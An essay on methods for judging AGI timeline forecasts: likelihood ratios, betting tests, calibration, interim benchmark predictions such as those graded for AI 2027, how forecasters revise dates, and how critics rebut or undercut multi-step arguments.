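By the end of 2030 her median has moved nine years later, though all she has learned is that AGI did not arrive. Over the same period, her probability that AGI arrives in 2031 has more than doubled, from 2.5% to 5.6%. A median can keep moving later indefinitely without any inconsistency. For example, someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it will always have a median between six and seven years away. Comparing a forecaster's new forecast with her old one, renormalized over the remaining years, shows whether she has changed her mind.

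The outcome of a forecast can be much stronger evidence against one of a forecaster's ideas than against her forecast as a whole. Suppose she reached her 55% for AGI by the end of 2030 by giving equal weight to two views. The first is that existing methods are enough, in which case she thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by then. The second is that AGI needs a new discovery, which lowers the chance to 20%. If 2030 ends without AGI, her probability for the first view should fall from 50% to about 11%, because that outcome had only a 10% chance under the first view and an 80% chance under the second. Her overall forecast put the chance of no AGI by then at 45%, so she has not done badly, but she should now largely abandon one of her reasons for expecting AGI soon.

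### Betting against a forecaster

In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), the statistician Glenn Shafer explains likelihood ratios in the more familiar terms of betting. He treats a forecaster's probabilities as the prices at which she will sell bets. A sceptic buys some, and the factor by which he multiplies his money measures the evidence against her. The sceptic doesn't need a theory of his own and can use play money, but he must declare each bet before anyone knows the outcome.

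At B's 5%, a ticket that pays $20 if AGI arrives by the deadline costs $1, and a sceptic who buys it ends up with $20 or nothing. A could make a less risky bet by paying B $1 for a ticket that pays $6 if AGI arrives by then and 74 cents if it doesn't. B should think this price fair, since 5% of $6 plus 95% of 74 cents comes to $1. In return, B could buy a $1 ticket from A that pays $1.36 if AGI doesn't arrive by the deadline and 17 cents if it does. The $6 and the $1.36 are the two likelihood ratios. Shafer proves that the return on any such bet is the likelihood ratio between some alternative forecast and the one being tested.

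He suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. On that scale, AGI by the deadline would merit attention as evidence against B but would be far from conclusive. A missed deadline would barely count against A. B would have to win 16 separate bets in a row on the same terms to turn $1 into more than $100.

Winnings multiply from one bet to the next, so a sceptic can build evidence against a forecaster without planning every bet at the start. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who gives probabilities for whatever he likes, such as rain one day and temperature the next. The sceptic starts with $1 and never risks more than he has. If he has $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence that the forecaster is bad at forecasting.

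Repeated misses by an AGI forecaster needn't add up to anything like that. Suppose a sceptic bets against the forecaster in the table every year from 2027 to 2030, each time staking all his money on AGI not arriving that year. At the prices she sets after renormalizing, he wins every bet and ends with $2.22. A single bet in 2027 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2030 would have paid the same. So a critic who says she has been wrong four years running makes one modest piece of evidence sound like four.

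Requiring bets to be declared in advance guards against a common unfair criticism. Shafer describes a scientist who tests 20 chemicals and finds one effect that would arise by chance 5% of the time. If she had staked $1 on each test, she would have spent $20 and won $20, so she would have no evidence of an effect. He adds that this judgment is too harsh if the first 19 tests were also promising. A critic does much the same if he looks through 20 AI predictions, each made with 95% confidence, and publicizes the one that failed.

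Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, replied that a sceptic can choose from countless bets and must justify his choice by the purpose of the study. With AI timelines, a published rival forecast can provide that justification. If forecaster A bets against forecaster B using A's own probabilities, the result measures exactly what they disagree about. Without a rival forecast, the sceptic has to justify his bet some other way.

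### Calibration

If a forecaster has a long record, her calibration offers a way to judge her without a rival.

In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid (2004) develops a version of Popper's approach. He argues that no single probability between 0 and 1 can be falsified, and that usually only a complete system of forecasts can. The system is falsified if an event to which it gives a probability of 1 fails to happen. For instance, a consistent forecaster who updates after every outcome must be certain that, in the long run, her average probability will match the frequency of the events, so a lasting mismatch would falsify her system. Dawid concedes that a definitive test would typically take infinitely many observations. Small samples can mislead. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, there is still a 15% chance that five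 or fewer will happen.

A well-calibrated forecaster can also know very little. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated. So is someone who says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, if it rains on nine-tenths of the first group and one-tenth of the second. Only the second person's forecasts help much in deciding whether to take an umbrella, and they have a better average Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.25 for the first person's.

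Dawid gives the extreme case of a sequence that strictly alternates between 0 and 1. A forecaster who says 50% every time passes the overall calibration test, even though each result is easy to predict. He would fail a test that checked every second result separately. A gambler who noticed the pattern would also expose him, by doubling his money with each bet and turning $1 into more than $1,000 in ten bets. Dawid considers such gambling a stronger test than calibration, because any forecaster who withstands every computable betting strategy will also pass the calibration tests.

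Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even how often it rains, can become well calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. The forecaster needs only a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, and a way to make random choices.

Without randomness, an opponent who controls the weather and can predict each forecast could make the forecaster badly wrong every time, by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine otherwise. To prevent this, the forecaster can keep a tally of how often it has rained after each forecast from 0% to 100%. It can't have rained on fewer than 0% of the days with a 0% forecast, or on more than 100% of the days with a 100% forecast. So unless some tally is already exactly right, there must be two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 41%, where it has rained too often after the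 lower one and too seldom after the higher one. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on how far off each tally is. Rain would improve the 41% tally and worsen the 40% one, and sunshine would do the reverse. Because the opponent can't tell which forecast is coming, he can't keep making the errors worse, and over time they become small.

This forecaster would still get a worse Brier score than a competent meteorologist. But his success shows that a good calibration record alone doesn't prove a forecaster understands the subject, though a bad record over many forecasts is still evidence against the forecaster.

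The arrival of AGI can't provide such a record because it is a single event. Splitting the forecast into yearly questions adds little, because an arrival in 2028 would settle the question for every later year at once. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts what research on AI forecasting should tackle, and validating partly unresolved forecasts was among the highest priorities.

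Forecasters can build a record on AI questions that resolve within months, but the answers often depend on the same underlying progress. Suppose that 20 advances all require one breakthrough, which has a 30% chance of happening this year and would lead to all of them by December. A forecaster who knows this gives each advance a 30% chance. At the end of the year, either all 20 have happened or none has, and she looks badly calibrated either way, even though 30% was the right probability. If the questions had resolved one at a time, she could have learned from the first and corrected her forecasts for the other 19.

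## Testing a forecast before its date: interim predictions and revised dates

Someone who has to decide in 2026 whether to believe a forecast for 2035 can't wait for the outcome. She can check the forecaster's interim predictions, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, and look at how the forecaster has revised the date.

### What an early miss can show

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and predicts that AI will score 90% on a coding test by the end of 2026. The best score turns out to be 70%. She can accept that AGI will probably come later than she thought. She can also reply that a fifth of the questions were faulty, that companies had stopped training their models for the test, or that AGI doesn't depend on the skill the test measures.

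The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. A scientist who derives a prediction from a theory also relies on other assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the scientist can conclude only that the theory or at least one of the other assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point beyond physics, and philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem.

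When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame another assumption instead of the theory being tested. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unknown planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later blamed another unknown planet for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet didn't exist, and Newton's theory was at fault. In both cases astronomers could check his explanation with a telescope. A forecaster who blames a missed prediction on faulty test questions should likewise be willing to predict the score on a corrected test.

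Likelihood ratios show how strongly a missed interim prediction should count against a forecast. Suppose one view is that AGI will arrive by 2030, another is that it is decades away, and the interim prediction is a benchmark score of 90%. If that score has an 80% chance on the first view and a 40% chance on the second, a miss favours the second view by a factor of three (0.6/0.2) and a hit favours the first by a factor of two (0.8/0.4). If the chances are 80% and 75%, a miss favours the second view by a factor of only 1.25, and a hit barely favours the first.

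An interim prediction is a strong test when people who disagree about when AGI will arrive also disagree about the interim result, and say so beforehand. The test is better if it measures something close to the milestone itself, and the measurement has to be accurate enough to show who was right.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

The AI 2027 scenario includes many dated numbers so that people can check them. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the numbers for 2025 with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each prediction, where 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall estimate was about 0.65, which they had raised to about 0.75 by July, with more data.

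| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | The path intended by the authors | 1.04 times as fast |
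| The same | The path on the graph they published | 0.66 times as fast |

The SWE-bench result is worse than it looks because the best score was already 72% when the scenario came out. It then rose by 2.5 points rather than the expected 13. The two figures for task length differ because the published graph contained an error. AI was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which line a critic uses.

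The method of averaging matters about as much. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. When they averaged over individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They consider the second method worse, and it would indeed give too much weight to a category with many similar predictions. But the gap between the methods is larger than the improvement they reported between February and July.

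Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own predictions. In their scenario, companies would give coding agents instructions through chat programs such as Slack and Teams. The two did not find much of this, but gave themselves credit for the spirit of the prediction because people were letting agents work more independently. Benaich, who requires every condition to hold, would have graded it more harshly.

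Outside assessments have been similar or more favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, estimated that events were only about a month behind the scenario, but the predictions it checked covered only the few months after the scenario's publication in April. Johannes Haus, a consultant, split the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses and estimated progress at about 70% of the projected level. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports his figure from an article in MIT Technology Review. According to that article, the scenario was largely right about revenue, electricity use, data centre spending, coding and hacking, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation.

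Progress at 65% of the scenario's speed could still be faster than its authors thought most likely, because the scenario had always been faster than their median forecasts. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65% of that speed, the 21 months become 32, so AI would take over coding in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. Even the later coding date was earlier than their medians for full coding automation, which were then 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

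The 2025 numbers also don't test the scenario's most important claim, which is that AI will speed up AI research so much that progress explodes in 2027. A sceptic who expects steady progress could have made much the same predictions for 2025. The measure closest to that claim is how much AI already speeds up research at AI companies. Lifland and Kokotajlo found this behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down only after the scenario was written, and AI Futures Project members have said they badly want better data on this speedup.

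### A survey that could not separate the two sides

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's progress over the year, and 421 did. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AGI soon, with half predicting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

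| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
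| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but revenue badly. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that starting from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, and assuming revenue would triple would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

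The median forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models did no better than chance. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating in each of four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised its ratings in all three. The average Brier score was therefore 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time, although three questions are too few to prove much. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

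People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people with longer timelines. But the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole survey, and the slight advantage of the group with longer timelines was not statistically significant. The results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one group's view of AGI to the other's.

One explanation is that people can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI describes his disagreement with Lifland as largely about how well benchmark scores track progress towards AGI. If so, no benchmark score can settle their disagreement. An AI could beat the experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to do their work, because the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback,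 while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

### Good measures with weak links, and the reverse

METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task AI can complete, was meant to be easier to interpret. In January 2026 the best measured model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the same date, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

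Cotra gave up on that forecast after seven weeks. METR had estimated the time horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Her new guess for December was a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

The 12-hour estimate alone could not have justified this, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The true figure could have been barely above that of Opus 4.5, or already beyond her 80th percentile for December. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and it had often guessed the human times instead of measuring them. Cotra relied more on Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of the 19 at least once, and on reports of AI agents completing well-specified projects that would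 take a person weeks. She also doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure time horizons through the rest of the year. If it couldn't, nobody could properly grade either of her forecasts.

The measure may also stop making sense at greater lengths. People usually divide a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks, so an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might be able to handle a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because somebody has to understand the whole project. Still, the possibility leaves forecasters unsure what time horizon they are waiting for. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon the Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to how much Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering the required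 time horizon makes the forecast date earlier even if the measured trend stays the same.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to measure "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies, because it had a clearer link to the Automated Coder. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to the Automated Coder. Their simplest calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

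Nobody knows how large uplift is today. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest possible figure. METR thought its result was too low, since programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had put their uplift at about 4. With everything else unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. If a forecaster's prediction about uplift fails, she can therefore reasonably blame the measurement, much as she can blame the link if her prediction about time horizon fails.

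### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

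The published evidence is based mainly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speedup. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

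Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* what METR's figures would mean for their own forecasts. They estimated that AI alone had sped progress up to 1.7 times its earlier pace, which is roughly the original pace of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. That pace would put the world five months ahead of AI 2027.

Less than three months earlier, their forecasting model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, even in the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive. That gives the model a log score of at least 3.2, where higher is worse, and the outcome would favour a rival who had given it 40% by a factor of more than ten. The group accepted that the model had been wrong.

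The model had been wrong by being too slow, however, so its error supported shorter timelines. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. They call this "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), and it is what they usually mean by AGI.

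The way the group repaired the model is open to question. One method was to keep only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This method in effect assumes that the model's inputs were wrong but its structure was right. If the structure is wrong, the few simulations that match the November estimate could be badly wrong about what comes next. The group also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and it described its search for the model's fault as highly preliminary.

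METR's estimate might also be wrong. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted over half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The evidence that outsiders can check is less decisive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If the speed-up were only 1.1, the AI Futures Project would have very little to explain.

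Another way to check the estimate is to work out what it implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did this without having worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so for AI to double the overall pace of progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress depends on the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about twelve times faster.

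Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he explains why he changed his mind. By his calculation, if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar choice, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which he converts into a speed-up of about 1.3. The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI asked about replacing its newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, not about working without AI. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is a good reason to distrust the polls.

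Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out training as the explanation but not the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more computing power. In a model by Greenblatt, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli cites Google DeepMind's recovery as further evidence, because the company caught up on public benchmarks without reporting an acceleration like Anthropic's.

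Even if METR is right about everything, many people who expect AGI late have little reason to change their minds. As Tadepalli says, they often doubt that an AI able to do AI research would quickly become expert in other fields, where data is slow to collect. Because METR studied only AI research, its report would give a likelihood ratio close to one between the view that expertise in other fields will follow in months and the view that it will take decades.

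Measurements inside other companies suggest the opposite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared AI 2027 with data on the tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were more than 110 times as long as those at the companies. Because this compares a projection based on benchmark tasks with messier everyday work, it is better evidence that time horizons exaggerate AI's usefulness than that AI has fallen behind on the benchmark. Such exaggeration would still matter a great deal to anyone who uses time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive.

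The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broadly believes METR but was unimpressed by the reaction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he gave a somewhat less than 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027, and argued that many of the people now changing their dates should have changed them months before. His complaint is about how forecasters revise their dates, and outsiders can examine that without settling who is right about AI.

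### Ten years of dates

Kokotajlo's record is long enough to show how revisions look, and how easily they mislead.

| When he held the view | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Machines match human intelligence | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | HLMI | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | The "point of no return" | 2030 |
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 |
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
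| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI, meaning TED-AI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

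The AI Futures Project guessed the first two medians from the 30% and then 40% chance he had given of arrival by 2040. The milestones also change. His December 2030 date, given in January 2026, was for TED-AI, while his November 2027 date, given in August, was for the Automated Coder, which he expects much sooner. Comparing the two dates would wrongly suggest that he had brought AGI forward by three years in seven months. His median for the Automated Coder had moved by about two years.

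Newspapers made a mistake of this kind in January 2026, when articles in *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and elsewhere compared the results of the AI Futures Project's new model with its old modal year instead of its old median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had included a note explaining the difference for two months. Several papers also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's assumptions by default. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later since April 2025. By April 2026 it had moved about a year and a half earlier again, because AI had improved at coding faster than he had expected.

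### Telling good revisions from bad ones

A forecaster who expects to raise her probability next month should raise it now. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and is waiting for the result of an experiment. She thinks the experiment has a 25% chance of success, which would move her to 60%. Otherwise it will fail, and she will move to 20%. Her expected probability after the result is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, the same as her current forecast. If the sum came to 40%, she would already have good reason to say 40%.

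A forecaster can still predict that she will probably lower her estimate. Her possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero, so unlikely news should change her estimate more than its absence does. An asymmetric reaction can therefore be rational, although Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". Suppose a forecaster had given a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR reported. If seeing it would raise her probability of some milestone from 30% to 78%, not seeing it should lower that probability only to 28%.

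The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, but not to medians, which drift later as time passes without AGI. A median that keeps moving earlier is harder to excuse. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. The passing years would have pushed it later, so either he met a series of real surprises or he reacted too little to each new development. His median then moved back to 2035, before moving earlier again in 2026.

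In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for whether people revise their probabilities too much or too little. They square each change in a forecaster's probability and add up the squares until the question is settled. If she is rational and starts at p, the total should average p(1 − p). If she starts at 30%, that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

A forecaster who stays at 30% until the answer arrives has a 70% chance of falling to 0%, a squared change of 0.09, and a 30% chance of rising to 100%, a squared change of 0.49. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The average total is the same if she learns in stages. The experiment above would add 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03 on average. Afterwards she would be at 60%, with an average of 0.24 still to come, or at 20%, with 0.16 still to come. The average remaining change is therefore 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.16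 = 0.18, which brings the total to 0.21.

In general, if q is her probability after some piece of news,

E[(q − p)²] = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]

where E means the average over everything that she might learn. The quantity p(1 − p) measures her uncertainty. It is largest at 50% and zero once she knows the answer. On average, then, she should move only as much as the news reduces her uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster moves from 30% to 60% and back twice, then learns that the answer is no. Her squared changes add up to 5 × 0.09, or 0.45, more than twice the 0.21 they should average. That alone doesn't show that she overreacted, because a total that can't be negative and averages 0.21 could still reach 0.45 up to 47% of the time. If her totals averaged 0.45 over 50 unrelated questions, luck would be a poor explanation.

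The test also works on questions that are still open, so it suits AGI forecasts. The forecaster's two swings added up to 0.36 of squared movement, but she ended back at 30%, as uncertain as when she started. Over many questions, more movement than the fall in uncertainty is a sign of overreaction, and less is a sign of the sluggishness that Mowshowitz complains about.

Medians are poorly suited to this test when the milestone changes, but they give a sense of scale. When Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, his chance of AGI by the end of 2030 must have been above 50%. In January 2026 it was about 50%. If it had been 70% before, the revision that newspapers reported would have contributed 0.04 (0.2 squared) to a total that should average 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3).

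## Refuting the argument: premises, inferences and independent evidence

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI by 2032. She argues that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks by then, and that any system that can do that can do most office work. One critic shows that her data on task length are unreliable. Another shows that nobody will be able to build the necessary data centres before 2040, without mentioning her tasks.

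The philosopher John Pollock called these two kinds of attack rebutting and undercutting. Evidence about the data centres rebuts her forecast because it is a reason to think the forecast false. The faults in her data undercut it because they are a reason to doubt that her evidence supports it. In Pollock's standard example, a wall looks red to you, which gives you a reason to think that it is red. A reliable friend's testimony that the wall is white rebuts that belief. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the wall undercuts it. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer evidence either way, since a white wall would look red too.

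The best-known critique of the AI 2027 timelines model is an undercutting attack. If such an attack succeeds completely, a reader who put the probability of AGI by 2032 at 60% because of the argument, and would otherwise have said 25%, should go back to 25% but has no reason to go lower.

### Must a critic answer the premises?

A critic who ignores a forecaster's argument can still be right about its conclusion, although forecasters often complain about being ignored and the complaint can be fair. US patent examiners, for example, can demand a working model of a claimed perpetual motion machine without first finding the flaw in the drawings, because the evidence that energy is conserved is much stronger than any evidence a drawing could provide.

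If an argument's premises guarantee its conclusion and the conclusion turns out to be false, at least one premise is false, but we may not be able to tell which from the evidence, as with Duhem's failed predictions. Suppose AGI will arrive by 2032 if and only if three independent premises are all true, and each has a 90% probability. The probability that all three are true is 73%. If we then learn that AGI won't arrive by 2032, the probability of each premise falls only to 63%, so each is still more likely true than false, even though at least one must be false.

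The premises of most timeline arguments only make the conclusion probable. A trend that has held for six years will usually hold for a seventh, but if it doesn't, the forecaster may have made no mistake.

Critics still have good reasons to address the premises. If we know which premise failed, we know what else to change our minds about. If the forecaster's data on task length are wrong, forecasts of automated coding that use the same data are also less reliable, whereas a shortage of data centres might not affect them. Addressing the premises also helps critics avoid counting evidence twice. A forecaster may have started with a low probability because nobody has ever built AGI, then raised it because of her argument. If a critic replies that nobody has ever built AGI, she has already taken that evidence into account.

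However, strictly requiring critics to engage with a forecast's argument would reward the wrong forecasters. An argument with 40 premises is more likely to contain a mistake than one with four, yet it takes ten times as much work to answer. A forecast that relies on unexplained judgement, as Lifland's "all-things-considered" dates partly do, has no stated premises to answer, so no critic could challenge it under this rule. It is more reasonable for the requirement to depend on what the critic claims. He can reject a date using strong enough evidence from any source, but to say that he has refuted the argument for it, he has to find the faulty step.

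### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assigned a probability to every premise in their 2023 contest entry, so readers can calculate how much each objection would change the total probability. Each step's probability assumes that the steps above it have succeeded. The last column gives the total if that one step were certain.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Total if this step were certain |
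|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 0.67% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 0.67% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 0.87% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.44% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
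| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.44% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.42% |
| All ten | 0.40% | |

In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders give their lowest probability, 16%, to the step in which the cost of running an AGI falls below $25 an hour. They reached this figure by comparing computers with brains. They guessed that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as many. They estimated that existing hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve no more than a hundredfold in 15 years. A critic could undercut this step by arguing that the brain is a poor guide to how much computation AGI needs. Rebutting it would require evidence that AGI will be cheap to run, such as a system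 that already does a wide range of human work for less than $25 an hour.

Even if that step were certain, the total would rise only to 2.5%, a quarter of the roughly 10% that the most doubtful contest judge believed. Making two steps certain would raise it to at most 6.2%, with cheap running costs and fast learning as the pair. Ruling out all five possible derailments (war, regulation, pandemic, depression and AI-caused delay) would raise it only to 1.1%. But if all five technical steps were certain, the total would be 38%, within the judges' range of about 10% to 45%.

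Which objections matter therefore depends on the claim being challenged. A critic could refute the title's figure of "<1%" by showing that the probability of cheap running costs is 41% instead of 16%. The broader claim that transformative AGI by 2043 is unlikely would still easily hold. To refute that claim, a critic would need to raise the probabilities of most of the technical steps or find a fault in the method that affects them all.

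### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the method has such a fault. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Yudkowsky points out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that once Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, while Silver's figures implied 25%.

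Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably erred by picturing the later stages as they looked in August 2015, instead of a world where Trump had already won four times and was clearly a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

Multiplying the initial probabilities of each step can greatly understate the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 30% chance. Each step initially has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 8%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 30%. Each success makes it more likely that the problem is easy, so the correct probabilities to multiply are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

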